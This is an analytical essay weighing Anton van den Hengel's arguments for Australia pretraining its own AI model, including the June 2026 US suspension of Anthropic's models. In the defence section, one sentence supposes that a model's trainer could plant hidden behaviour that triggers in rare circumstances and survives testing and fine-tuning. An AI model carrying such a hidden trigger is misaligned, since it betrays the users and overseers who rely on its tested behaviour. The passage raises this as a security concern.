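# Anton van den Hengel's case for sovereign Australian AI

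## What van den Hengel proposes, and where he has argued for it

Anton van den Hengel is a professor of machine learning at Adelaide University and the founding director of the university's Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML). He argues that Australia should build its own artificial intelligence (AI) models instead of depending on models from the United States and China. Advocates call this sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a country controls well enough to make its own choices. People disagree about how much control that takes. Some would accept running a foreign model on Australian computers, while van den Hengel wants Australians to train a model from scratch.

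### Career and interests

Van den Hengel came to AI through computer vision, which aims to extract information about the world from images. He had finished a law degree and bought a suit for his first day as a lawyer before he returned to the University of Adelaide, according to *Anton van den Hengel's journey from intellectual property law to computer vision*, a profile by Amazon Science, part of a company that later employed him. He completed a doctorate there in 2000 and built a vision research centre that grew from four members to more than 130. His best-known work is on visual question answering, in which a computer is given a picture and a question about it in ordinary language and has to answer immediately.

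He turned the vision centre into AIML in 2018. In April 2020 he left to become a director of applied science at Amazon, where he set up its machine learning research group in Adelaide. He kept a part-time university post as director of AIML's Centre for Augmented Reasoning, which the Australian Government has backed with A$20 million since 2021. The Amazon job lasted four years, according to his University of Adelaide staff profile, *Prof Anton Van Den Hengel*, which puts its end in 2024. By September of that year, InnovationAus' *Lack of investment has created an 'AI cargo cult' in Australia* described him as a former Amazon director.

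Accounts of his other titles conflict. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *Anton van den Hengel* says he stayed on as director of AIML after moving to Amazon, but Simon Lucey held that job from at least April 2022 until September 2026 (Adelaide University, *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture*, 2026). Van den Hengel's staff profile says he has been AIML's chief scientist since 2019. AIML's 2022 and 2023 reports call him director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, and its July 2024 report calls him chief scientist. AIML's *Our people* now lists him as "Chief Scientist and Founding Director".

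AIML stands to gain if the government pays for a national model or the research around one. According to ATSE's seminar notice *Why Foundational AI Matters!* (2025), it is the country's largest machine learning research group and secured more than A$100 million in funding under Lucey. Van den Hengel also belongs to the Kingston AI Group, 14 AI experts who have asked the federal government since 2023 for A$1 billion for AI research and development. About half of that would go to skills, including at universities, so he is asking for money that would partly pass through institutions like his own. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

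Van den Hengel makes this case despite his ties to American companies. In InnovationAus' *Sovereign capability in AI is a national security issue*, he wrote that AIML might never have started without its founding partner, the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin. He called this "an irony not lost on me" and added that no Australian company was sophisticated enough for such an arrangement. Google and Facebook have helped to fund his research. He also argued publicly for sovereign capability in 2022 and 2023 while working for Amazon, whose cloud business earns money when Australians rent foreign computing services. This may suggest that he is sincere, though Amazon could just as well sell the computing power for an Australian model.

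### How developers make a model, and five degrees of independence

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are foundation models trained mainly on text.

The first and most expensive stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text from the ones before it. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The United States Studies Centre's *Why Australia shouldn't pursue sovereign AI* uses the technical term for this, self-supervision. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the errors and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment on a much smaller set of data chosen for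 a purpose, such as a collection of Australian court judgments.

Both stages need compute, the processing power used to train or run models. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so fine-tuning a model on one ten-thousandth of its pretraining text takes about one ten-thousandth of the compute. A country with modest means can therefore fine-tune almost any model it can download, but may hesitate to pretrain one. Running a finished model also takes compute each time someone queries it, so even a country that trains nothing has to own or rent machines.

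Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machines. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Only the United States and China develop frontier AI, according to Merchant (2026) in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, so Australia depends on American permission for the best models.

A country can use these systems with five degrees of independence, here from the least to the most:

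1. Calling a foreign model over the internet. The model runs on its developer's machines, and the developer or its government can end the service. On 12 June 2026 Australians lost access to Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model in the world, when its American developer Anthropic suspended foreign access under a directive from Washington, as The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* recounts. Access returned on 1 July.
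2. Using a foreign company's model hosted in Australia. Sensitive data can stay in the country. The company still owns the model, however, and decisions about access, pricing and development may still fall to "foreign boardrooms", in the words of the Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate*.
3. Running a foreign open-weight model on Australian machines. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy that Australians have already downloaded, but its developer chose the training data and may stop releasing new versions. Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian, suggested in 2025 that Australia could simply use models from elsewhere. "Yes, we can. Until we can't" was the reply in InnovationAus' *Scott Farquhar is wrong*.
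4. Fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model. Australian developers can add local knowledge and change how the model behaves, and they learn something about training along the way. They still start from someone else's work, with whatever gaps and slants its pretraining left.
5. Pretraining one's own model. Australian developers choose the data, know what went in and can make the next version themselves.

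The scale measures only control over the model. It doesn't measure quality, so a model that Australians pretrained could be fully theirs and still much weaker than the American one it replaced. It also leaves out hardware, which matters under the strictest definitions of sovereign capability. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, described sovereign capability as the ability to use technologies effectively "in the absence of any inputs sourced from other countries". Even an Australian model would not qualify under that definition if it ran on imported chips.

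Other definitions are less demanding. Professor Nicholas Davis told a Senate inquiry that a sovereign model might be one that a government controls for its own secure use, one that reflects national data, values and languages, or one that a country trains from scratch. The inquiry's report, the Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, sets out his list alongside CSIRO's definition. Australia could get the first two of these characteristics by fine-tuning an open-weight model and running it on government machines, but the third requires pretraining. Measuring sovereignty on a scale also avoids a problem that the Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) identifies in the wider debate, where people treat sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks. The institute's own tool rates 103 separate AI capabilities.

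### Which degree he is asking for

Van den Hengel wants Australia to pretrain its own AI models. He was most explicit about this in January 2025, in *The case for Australian AI*, an essay for the investment newsletter Firstlinks. He wrote that Australia needed AI developed by Australians on Australian data, and that downloading a foreign model to fine-tune it "undermines our economic future, because it doesn't build Australian capability". He objects to what a country fails to learn if it only fine-tunes, not to the technique itself. His publications include *RandLoRA* (2025), a paper on how to fine-tune large models more efficiently.

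Nine months later he sounded less demanding. At the Julia Gillard Public Lecture in Adelaide, a panel discussion led by the former prime minister, he defined sovereign AI as the capability Australia needs "to determine our own destiny". He said the country did not have to "replicate the whole American system" and needed only enough expertise to find its own way. Skilled people who fine-tune open-weight models might satisfy that definition alone. But he also told the audience that the only way to gain control was to "build our own AI", according to the University of Adelaide's *We are many orders of magnitude short on our investment* (2025).

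The two statements fit together if he means a model in one case and an industry in the other. Australia could pretrain a model without matching America's leading laboratories, its chip designers or its spending on data centres. He had made this distinction before, in September 2024, when he called it "ridiculous" to ask whether Australia could outcompete Microsoft, because it didn't need to. The January essay says that Australia must build "its own infrastructure, not rent it from overseas", which suggests something bigger than a model. But it also describes LLMs themselves as critical infrastructure, so the phrase need not be a demand for Australian chips and data centres.

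His definition requires expertise, and pretraining is one way to get it. To show that Australia must pretrain a model, he still has to show that people learn the important skills by doing so and would not learn them by fine-tuning. He plainly believes this. In Information Age's *What DeepSeek's rise could mean for Australian AI*, he said an Australian LLM would be "a subsidiary benefit", and the real benefit would be people who know how to build LLMs and can move quickly to whatever comes next. If he is right, the model could be far behind the frontier and still serve its purpose. But that makes it hard to say how large or how good the model must be, and he sets no size, budget or performance target in the January essay.

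In 2024, van den Hengel compared depending on foreign LLMs to running an Australian business on electricity shipped from the United States. He also said that Australia did not refuse to install a power system because Americans and Germans had invented it. This is a good argument against calling a foreign model over the internet. But the closest match to a power system that uses foreign inventions and runs at home is a foreign open-weight model on Australian machines. The comparison gives little reason to go further and pretrain a model in Australia, so that part of his case depends on his claim about skills.

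### From the 2022 book to the Gillard lecture

Van den Hengel was already making the general case before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April of that year AIML and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence: Your Questions Answered*. Its 16 authors included the country's chief defence scientist and a sitting senator. They urged Australia to commit to sovereign AI research and innovation or risk being left behind, according to the University of Adelaide's announcement, *Tech and defence experts call to build 'AI Australia'*. In it, Lucey spoke of "critical sovereign capabilities" in areas including defence and cybersecurity. Van den Hengel talked about data, which he said Australians had given away to "essentially three companies" that used it to recommend the next product to buy. The announcement did not mention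 a national language model.

On 31 May 2023, van den Hengel joined a panel at Parliament House in Canberra called "Australia's ChatGPT Moment". Science & Technology Australia, the peak body for the sciences, organised it for a cross-party group of parliamentarians, and AIML was a sponsor. He told them that Australia was "largely a place where other countries come to collect data" (Science & Technology Australia, *Australia must not miss our ChatGPT moment*, 2023). When an audience member asked which datasets the country needed to control, he named its health data. He said overseas companies were coming specifically to mine it, and that Australia should handle its data as it handles other natural resources (Eichler, *AIML heads to Canberra*).

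The other panellists shared his urgency but had different emphases. Svetha Venkatesh of Deakin University wanted small and medium-sized firms to build AI fit for their own purposes, a more modest aim than a national model. Joanna Batstone of Monash University raised the geopolitical risk of Australia being "cut off" from technology others had developed. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three years later.

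Van den Hengel extended the argument to defence in an InnovationAus article that dates from late 2023, judging by the events it mentions. His request became specific on 16 July 2024, when he asked the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence for an LLM that Australians would develop and train on Australian data, according to the University of Adelaide's *'AI is the technology of our time'* (2024). In September he told an InnovationAus event at Old Parliament House that Australia had become an "AI cargo cult", standing on the beach hoping that someone else's AI would turn up.

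The Firstlinks essay and the Information Age interview date from late January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just unsettled American technology stocks with a model it said was cheap to train. The Gillard lecture followed on 23 October. That month the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (2025) publicised an InnovationAus article in which van den Hengel warned that Australia could fall behind because its companies rarely publish AI research. Much of this record comes from AIML, its university or an outlet he writes for, and it contains few hard questions.

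His most recent easily found statements date from October 2025, before the American suspension of June 2026. Others have pressed the case since. In October 2026, local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that the government must build domestic capability from the ground up and not rely solely on US companies training frontier models in Australia. They wanted the government to buy from local firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements, according to Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*.

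## The economic argument: skills and new companies

Van den Hengel's economic case is that a country which only buys AI will get poorer. He set it out in the Firstlinks essay of January 2025, after giving senators much of it in July 2024. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. AI lets a few global firms serve each new customer at almost no extra cost.
2. Those firms displace local industries, including farming and mining.
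3. Technology that anyone can download gives nobody an advantage over competitors.
4. People who build AI models gain the skills from which new firms come.
5. So Australia should build a model.

He didn't number the steps himself. He stated the third step most clearly in February 2025, when answering the chief executive of Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company.

### Google, Uber and the industries they displaced

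Van den Hengel's main example in the essay is Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin were doctoral students at Stanford when they realised they could treat internet search as a problem in matrix algebra. Their method scored each page by the scores of the pages linking to it, so ranking the web meant solving a huge set of simultaneous equations. It gave better results than other search engines and attracted more users. Their searches gave Google more data, which it used to improve its results further, until nobody could catch up. Google then moved into advertising. Each additional search or advertisement cost it almost nothing, and newspapers lost the classified advertising that had supported them.

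In a similar example, he says Uber's founders saw that taxi drivers and passengers had conflicting interests and that many private cars sat idle, so they used AI to connect drivers with passengers. He writes that Uber takes 30% of every transaction, and that a taxi licence is now worth less than a tenth of its value before Uber, even though legislation had protected taxi drivers and theirs was a very local business. Many established businesses, he writes, now face the question of "whether they want to be Uber, or Uber drivers".

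Andrew Charlton, the federal assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, uses the same examples. He said Google and Meta take about 71 cents of every dollar that Australians spend on digital advertising, and Uber has roughly 80% of the rideshare market. Australians adopted these services faster than almost anyone, he said, "and we got cleaned out". His figures support van den Hengel's claims about taxis and advertising.

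LLMs fit the pattern less well because they need compute for every query. In *Why Australia needs to turn compute into Sovereign AI*, a lecture from August 2026, Charlton roughly estimates that 35 to 45 cents of each dollar a customer pays a frontier AI company goes to the computing equipment that runs the models, and about five cents goes to electricity. Google could serve an extra customer for almost nothing, but a developer with those costs can't. Neither can a startup that builds its product on the developer's model, since it pays for each query too.

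Van den Hengel's argument is also harder to make for farming and mining than for taxis. He told the senators that the Uber model applied to those industries just as much, "if not more so", but the University of Adelaide's account of his testimony doesn't explain how. Perhaps a foreign firm would own the software that finds the ore or manages the farm, and take a share of the income while Australians did the physical work. But nobody can replace an Australian ore body the way Uber could replace licensed taxis with other people's cars. Charlton argues that owning the ore kept so much of the income from the resources boom in Australia, through wages, taxes and royalties. A mining company that owns its ore can also change software suppliers.

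To show the senators how exposed Australia was, van den Hengel said that it ranked 93rd of 133 countries for economic complexity, just below Uganda, and was falling. That figure is more than two years old. Such rankings are based on how varied a country's exports are and how few other countries can produce them, so a country that sells mostly ore, gas and grain will rank low even if it is rich. Charlton notes that Australians became some of the wealthiest people in the world while critics were calling their economy a quarry. The rank may still be a warning about what happens when demand for ore falls. But the usual rankings rely mainly on exports of goods, so even a very successful Australian AI company might barely change Australia's rank.

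Another of his comparisons is misleading because it overstates Amazon's size. In the essay, he ranks the company above Ireland, Norway and Austria by comparing its revenue with their GDP. Revenue includes what Amazon pays its suppliers, whereas GDP counts only the value a country adds.

### Whether a company has to own the technology it builds on

The third step in van den Hengel's argument separates him from people who simply want more Australian technology companies. He told Information Age that nobody could build an Australian Google, Uber or Facebook "on downloaded technology", because everybody else could download it too.

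Uber itself is a poor example of this. It wrote its own software for matching drivers with passengers, but its app runs on phones with Apple's or Google's operating systems and finds cars using the American government's satellites. Taxi companies could use the same phones and satellites, so Uber's advantage came from what it built on top of them and from the drivers and passengers it signed up. Canva, the Australian design software company, was already a technology giant when it bought a developer of AI models in 2024.

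According to the Lowy Institute (2025), Australian startups have flourished by building applications on multinational companies' infrastructure, but this reliance limits Australia's ability to create platforms that become more valuable as more people join (network effects). A company that depends on a foreign platform can grow large and still have to accept the platform's prices and rules.

Another difficulty is that the third step counts against an Australian LLM as much as a foreign one. If the Australian model's developers let anyone download it, competitors abroad will have it too. If they reserve it for Australian firms, those firms will gain an advantage only if it is better than what their competitors already use, and van den Hengel doesn't promise that it would be. The advantage therefore has to come from the people who build the model, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth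 step.

### Training people by training a model

Van den Hengel seems to accept this. In February 2025, a few weeks after calling the LLM itself a subsidiary benefit, he said that "the way you build skills in building LLMs is to build an LLM". He had also told the senators that the capability Australians gained from the work would stay in the country.

People learn skills from pretraining a model that they don't learn from fine-tuning one. A pretraining team has to collect and clean an enormous amount of text, choose the model's design, and predict from small trial runs how a larger model will perform. It also has to split the work among many chips and keep them running together for weeks, even as some fail. People who fine-tune a downloaded model skip most of this because its developer has already done it.

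It is less clear that new Australian companies need these particular skills. Charlton suggests that local firms might, for example, fine-tune an open model for mining safety or crop disease. To do that, people need to find good data, adapt the model and test whether it works, all of which they can learn without pretraining a model. Charlton thinks a mid-sized organisation could now use its own data to make an open model better than a frontier system at a narrow, valuable task. Pretraining experience matters more to someone who wants to start a company that competes with model developers, or who expects the next important technology to require similar engineering. Van den Hengel is thinking mainly of that next technology.

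Van den Hengel has not said how large the model should be, but he considers projects like Kangaroo LLM too small. That project, which relied largely on unpaid volunteers, set out in 2024 to build an open-source Australian model. He told Information Age that such efforts were "fantastic" for building enthusiasm but that the country had to work "at a much greater scale". That is reasonable if the aim is to learn how to run thousands of chips at once. Most of the other skills could be learned on a small model, since its builders go through the same stages and can more easily start again after a mistake. Building a series of small models might well train more people than spending the same money on one large model.

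Other kinds of work could train people too. Social Cyber proposes a dedicated visa for specialists and year-long placements in projects that use AI, such as automating how an agency sorts its cases. The placements would teach people to apply AI, and the visa would bring in some who can already build it. Research posts would be closer to what van den Hengel wants, because they could let people study training methods without producing a national model. He proposed something similar when he said that Telstra should have put its AI money into an Australian lab, whose staff would probably go on to start companies.

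The history of Mistral, France's best-known AI company, supports his claim that people who know how to build models go on to start companies. Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023, and within two years it was Europe's most valuable AI company, according to The Strategist. But these founders came from American-owned laboratories, and France didn't have to build a national LLM to train them. Australia could try to copy this by attracting foreign laboratories, although the local firms in Hendry's report didn't want the country to rely on that alone.

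Van den Hengel cites as a success story Leonardo.Ai, an Australian startup that released an image-generating model called Phoenix in June 2024. Canva bought the company that year, and he called the purchase a "fantastic example" of a local company seeing the value of domestic AI. The sale shows that Australians can build a generative model and sell the business to an Australian buyer, but not that the country needs a national LLM. Phoenix generates images, and whether Leonardo's staff pretrained it from scratch or adapted someone else's model, they built it when there was no national LLM for them to learn on.

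The trained people would also have to stay in Australia. Van den Hengel gave no figures in the essay or the two interviews on how many Australian AI researchers emigrate, but some of his remarks suggest that many might. He complained that the benefits of Telstra's spending would go to India because "the economic drivers for research are more favourable" there. He also told the senators that garment-making had left Australia for countries with better productivity. Engineers who have just learned to build LLMs can move more easily than a factory, and American companies will pay a great deal for them. Some may work for foreign companies without emigrating, as he did for Amazon in Adelaide, but the companies would then own their work.

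Kim's *AI in Australia's interests* takes retention more seriously and recommends incentives to stay, better migration settings and investment in applied skills. It cites the Tech Council's count of about 33,600 AI workers in Australia in 2023 and its suggestion that the sector might need 200,000 by 2030. A project that trained 300 model builders would fill about 0.2% of that gap. A few hundred people could still matter if some of them started a company like Mistral, but the benefit would then depend on a handful of founders, and the project wouldn't meet the country's general need for AI skills.

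### The case for applying AI and leaving LLMs to others

Vicki Brady, Telstra's chief executive, put the opposing view on an earnings call in February 2025. She said building LLMs was "a global game" in which Australia didn't need to invest, and that the country should be "really brilliant at how we apply AI". Telstra had just finalised a joint venture with the consulting firm Accenture and was prepared to spend A$700 million on AI over seven years. The venture would involve 726 roles in Australia and India, but Telstra wouldn't confirm how many were in India.

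Van den Hengel told Information Age that this was "ridiculous" and called it an "AI surrender policy" that would turn Australia into an "economic backwater". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, also wanted Australian LLMs, partly to build national capability and partly to work on problems that no other country would solve, such as protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, declined to comment on whether Australia should develop its own LLMs.

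Optus, Telstra's main rival, took a middle position. Its head of emerging AI, Jesse Arundell, told Information Age that sovereign capability was "incredibly important" to the economy, but argued that having an Australian foundation model wasn't the key question. Optus was then rolling out an internal AI system that ran on Anthropic's Claude.

There is only weak evidence that Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, is on Brady's side, where people often place him. In the InnovationAus reply to Farquhar's July 2025 National Press Club address, Simon Kriss, an AI consultant, paraphrases him as suggesting that Australia could simply use foreign models. The published text of the speech, *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia’s AI future and techno optimism* (Farquhar, 2025), has no such statement. But that text is edited, and journalists asked questions after the speech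 (Riley, *News Wrap*), so Farquhar may well have said it.

In the published text, Farquhar said that "the real economic transformation happens at the application layer", meaning the products and services people build with models. He wanted governments to adopt AI quickly and Australia to host data centres for Southeast Asia. His example was Singapore, which opened a container port well before most of its regional rivals and grew rich on it. Singapore hadn't invented container shipping, and other ports were free to adopt it, so the example is a good reply to van den Hengel's third step. An early adopter with a favourable location can gain a lasting advantage from technology that everybody can get. By September, Farquhar was warning that Australia wouldn't succeed globally if it only imported technology (Sinha, 2025, *Innovate, don't just import AI, tech industry group chief tells Australia*).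 He and van den Hengel both want Australian AI companies, and disagree mainly about whether those companies need an Australian LLM first.

Both Farquhar and his critic, Kriss, had interests in the matter. The Tech Council represents Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which sell the models Australians would use without a local alternative. About a month after replying to Farquhar, Kriss helped launch a company that intends to build Australian LLMs, according to *Sovereign Australia AI launches to bring LLM creation onshore* (Pollock, 2025).

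Some of van den Hengel's own figures support Farquhar's position at least as well as his. He told the senators that AI "improves productivity 80% of the time", but the university's account doesn't give a source or specify whether he was counting companies, projects or tasks. If the figure is right, it is a reason to use AI, whoever built it. In the essay, he cites "various economic reports" for a potential value of more than A$300 billion over the next decade. If that is a total, it averages more than A$30 billion a year. Farquhar cited Tech Council research that put the gain at up to A$115 billion a year by 2030, nearly four times as much, if Australian businesses adopted existing tools. These estimates are too far apart to settle much, and neither isolates what Australia would gain by building its own model.

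Other opponents argue against competing with the leading AI companies, which van den Hengel doesn't propose. Holden (2025) calls the idea of the Australian government competing with OpenAI and Google "flat-out delusional", and Shen (2026), in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*, writes that the country can't "brute force" its way to the frontier. A model that exists mainly to train people doesn't have to reach the frontier. The United States Studies Centre raises a more relevant objection. In fields where success depends on reasoning or scientific discovery, a firm that uses a weaker model loses income to competitors with a stronger one. This loss would be serious if the government pressed Australian firms to use the national model. Firms would avoid it if the builders learned on that model while everyone else kept using American ones, but then the model would hardly be the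 "critical infrastructure" that van den Hengel's essay describes.

Brady and Farquhar don't explain who will keep the profits once every company uses the same tools. Charlton does, and agrees with van den Hengel that adoption alone doesn't necessarily bring a lasting national advantage. As a technology spreads, competition passes much of the gain to customers, while the owners of scarce assets such as chips and models keep the more durable returns. Charlton estimates that Australians already spend A$5–8 billion a year on AI, mostly abroad, and that this could reach A$20–40 billion within a decade. An Australian LLM would keep only part of that money in the country, because its developers would still have to import the chips. The share that goes to models, software and research isn't all profit either, since many frontier companies spend more developing their next model than they earn from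 the current one.

Charlton proposes specialising open models with Australian data and making data-centre companies share their compute with local startups and researchers. This is the fourth of the five degrees of independence, one short of what van den Hengel wants. It would let Australians start companies sooner and risk less money, but they would still depend on foreign developers to release good models. To justify the extra step, van den Hengel would need evidence that people who have pretrained a model start more companies, or better ones, than people who have only adapted one, and that they do so in Australia. His closest evidence is Mistral and Leonardo.Ai, but neither grew out of a national LLM.

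## Security, data, values and influence

Van den Hengel also argues for Australian AI on grounds of defence, control of data, Australian values and influence over the technology. He often makes these arguments together, but they don't all require the same degree of independence. For example, Australia would need far less independence to keep a hospital's records in the country than to fight a war without its allies' technology.

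### Defence

Van den Hengel made the defence case for sovereign AI in a late-2023 InnovationAus article on national security. He wrote that AI "isn't something we can buy off the shelf" from allies in the hope that it works. He also wrote that China was "miles ahead" and was using AI throughout its military, while the Australian government's 112-page Defence Strategic Review mentioned AI once.

As in his economic argument, he reasoned that technology adopted from elsewhere "provides no competitive advantage". This reasoning is less convincing for armies than for companies. A company competes with everyone who can buy the same product, but Australia doesn't expect to fight the United States. If the United States sold a system to Australia and refused to sell it to China, Australia would have an advantage over China without inventing anything.

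Van den Hengel's main example is Ukraine, which he says built its own AI platform for military intelligence. The platform uses computer vision to find troops and vehicles in satellite, aerial and ground images, and language processing to search unencrypted radio traffic. He acknowledges that Ukraine did this "with significant help from Western allies". The example shows the value of having domestic engineers who can adapt AI to the war their country is fighting. Nothing in his account suggests that Ukraine had to pretrain a foundation model first.

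In the article, van den Hengel asks for research. He argues that the best AI scientists work in universities and won't join a classified laboratory that stops them from publishing. He proposes that defence officials write an unclassified "euphemism" for a secret problem. University researchers would solve this substitute openly, and the officials would apply the solution to the real problem in secret. He cites DARPA, the American defence research agency, which has funded open research for decades and helped to produce the internet and GPS.

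The method depends on a good substitute, so the official must remove enough detail to protect the secret but not so much that the solution is to an easier problem. Publishing the solution also lets China read it, which is awkward for van den Hengel, who thinks that technology from elsewhere gives no advantage. He could reply that the military's data would stay secret and that Australia would still have the people who did the work. That is a good case for paying researchers, including those at his own institute, but they could do most of this work without a national LLM. CSIRO is already doing something similar with Defence's science and technology group. Its *Criticality of Sovereign AI Capability for Australian Defence* lists developing Australian algorithms alongside evaluating and customising imported systems.

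Trust is a better reason to pretrain a model for defence. Whoever trains a model could teach it to behave badly in rare circumstances that later tests might miss, and fine-tuning might not remove the behaviour. This is a serious worry because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. An Australian developer that pretrained its own model could at least know what was in the training data.

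However, the Australian model would probably be weaker. Merchant argues that a model below the frontier may do a task well enough in isolation but still fall short when an opponent has a stronger one. *In search of sovereign AI capability*, an article published by Open Forum, accepts that Australia is unlikely to match American and Chinese frontier models, but still recommends having the capacity to train Australian models for national security and critical infrastructure in case "the world really goes south". These positions are compatible, because the armed forces could use American models in normal times and keep an Australian one in reserve. A downloaded model they had tested thoroughly might be almost as good a reserve, though, and would cost much less.

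Even a generous agreement with an American developer might not last. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*, from September 2026, compares the problem to that of the F-35 fighter, which needs continual reprogramming to stay useful. Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce data for their aircraft. AI developers replace their products much faster. Australia could negotiate perfect access to a frontier model and find within six months that the developer had replaced it.

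### What Australians lost in June 2026

The US suspension of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the best available test of van den Hengel's warnings about dependence. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. Both are built on the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic reserved Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software security flaws, for selected organisations. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

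Australians lost Fable for less than three weeks. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot (2026), in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, point out that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia had no warning and no backup plan. But the model had been public for only two or three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also said that all its other models would keep working. In *Our response to the US ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the legal AI company Isaacus told its customers that it predicted the order would affect few users in practice.

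What happened with Mythos is harder to establish. Information Age reported that in early June Anthropic had offered an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to Australia's security agencies and the companies that protect its critical infrastructure. When Capital Brief contacted nearly 40 companies and agencies, none would confirm having it, and the four biggest banks were still waiting for access. Anthropic's statement implies that Mythos Preview should have remained available after the order. Yet The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* said that allies' permissions to use Mythos "evaporated overnight", and Information Age reported in early July that Australian agencies still hadn't regained access, even though the public had Fable back. Australia's cyber defenders may have lost a tool they were using, or only one they were about to get.

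The precedent set by the US export controls matters more than the three weeks they lasted. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this appears to be the first time Washington has applied export controls to the use of a frontier model rather than to chips. It did not exempt Australia or its other intelligence partners. When the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls, he kept the right to reimpose them. By August the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was describing foreign control of AI suppliers as a risk for company boards to consider (iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026)).

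Hosting the models in Australia would not have helped, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were. This is a problem for Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who said after the suspension that he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia. Data centres there could bring investment, but Anthropic would still have to obey American law.

A downloaded model would have kept running. ASPI's *US export controls on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted* (2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could match Mythos at some kinds of flaw-finding. Australian security agencies may well refuse to use a Chinese model for that work, which is an argument for a trusted alternative. An Australian model would also have kept running, but it could have replaced Mythos only if it had been nearly as good at the same tasks.

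Training a model that good would require many American-designed chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asks whether a US administration that withheld Fable would sell other countries enough chips to copy it. This is a strong objection to trying to match the best models, but a weaker one to van den Hengel's proposal, which could start with a smaller model. Gatra Priyandita of ASPI recommends that Australia negotiate privileged access to American models, work with a wider range of partners and learn to evaluate AI systems for itself. Australia could do all of this without a national LLM, although people who had built one would probably be good at evaluating others.

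### Data

Van den Hengel's complaints about data in 2022 and 2023 were mostly about foreign companies collecting it and profiting from it. Many supporters of sovereign AI also worry that Australians send sensitive information abroad whenever they use a foreign AI service. This can happen even when the service is careful. Anthropic, for example, required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

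An open-weight model that Australians run on their own machines already solves this second problem. A hospital could use one to answer questions about patients' records on a machine with no internet access. Renting a foreign company's model in an Australian data centre gives less protection, since American law can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad.

Australian companies already sell this kind of protection. Rachel and Michael Gately, the founders of Trellis Data, won an entrepreneurs' award in Canberra in September 2026. *Canberra co-founders win Pearcey award for sovereign AI* (Salivio, 2026) reports praise for their software because it keeps sensitive government and defence data in the country, which it does without a national LLM.

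A national LLM would do little to stop foreign companies collecting data. Australians would still use Google and Facebook, and privacy law would still determine what those companies could keep. If overseas firms are mining health data, as van den Hengel told parliamentarians in 2023, the government can restrict their access or charge for it. His comparison with natural resources supports this approach, since a country can collect royalties on its ore without manufacturing the mining equipment. Australians could use the data at home to train their own model, but they could also use it to fine-tune a foreign open-weight model.

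Fine-tuning does raise a new question about ownership. The Lowy Institute imagines a defence model that improves, perhaps at recognising an adversary's submarines, after training on years of intelligence marked AUSTEO, or "Australian Eyes Only". The marking still controls who can read the original files, but it doesn't settle who controls the skill the model learned from them. If an American company owns, hosts and updates the model, Australia could lose some control over that skill. Australia could avoid this without pretraining a model, by fine-tuning an open-weight one on its own machines and keeping the new parameters secret.

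### What would make a model Australian

At the Gillard lecture, van den Hengel said the AI Australians use "is built in California and in China". The concern is that such models reflect their makers' cultures and interests. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University told Information Age after the June suspension that Australia should have models designed around its own values, regulations and industries.

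Developers influence a model's values at several stages. They choose the text for pretraining, which determines much of the model's knowledge and assumptions. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, or on people's ratings of its answers, and this strongly affects its tone, its treatment of political questions and the requests it refuses. A business that uses the finished model can add its own standing instructions. With a suitable open-weight model, Australians could do everything after pretraining themselves. They could correct its advice on tenancy law, for instance, or have Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities judge how it describes their history.

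However, developers can use fine-tuning to correct only the faults they notice, and a slant in the pretraining text may survive in answers that nobody thought to test. Pretraining a model in Australia would give its developers more control over such slants, but the control would be limited because an LLM needs far more text than Australians have written. Most of the training data would still come from overseas, much of it from the United States.

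Some opponents of sovereign AI think this hardly matters. The United States Studies Centre argues that Australia and the United States have similar views on how to develop, use and govern AI. But countries with similar views on policy can still have different interests. Fortune (2026) reports that when Lutnick lifted the June controls, he said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He was probably thinking about security, not culture, but an Australian might reasonably ask what would happen if those interests conflicted with Australia's.

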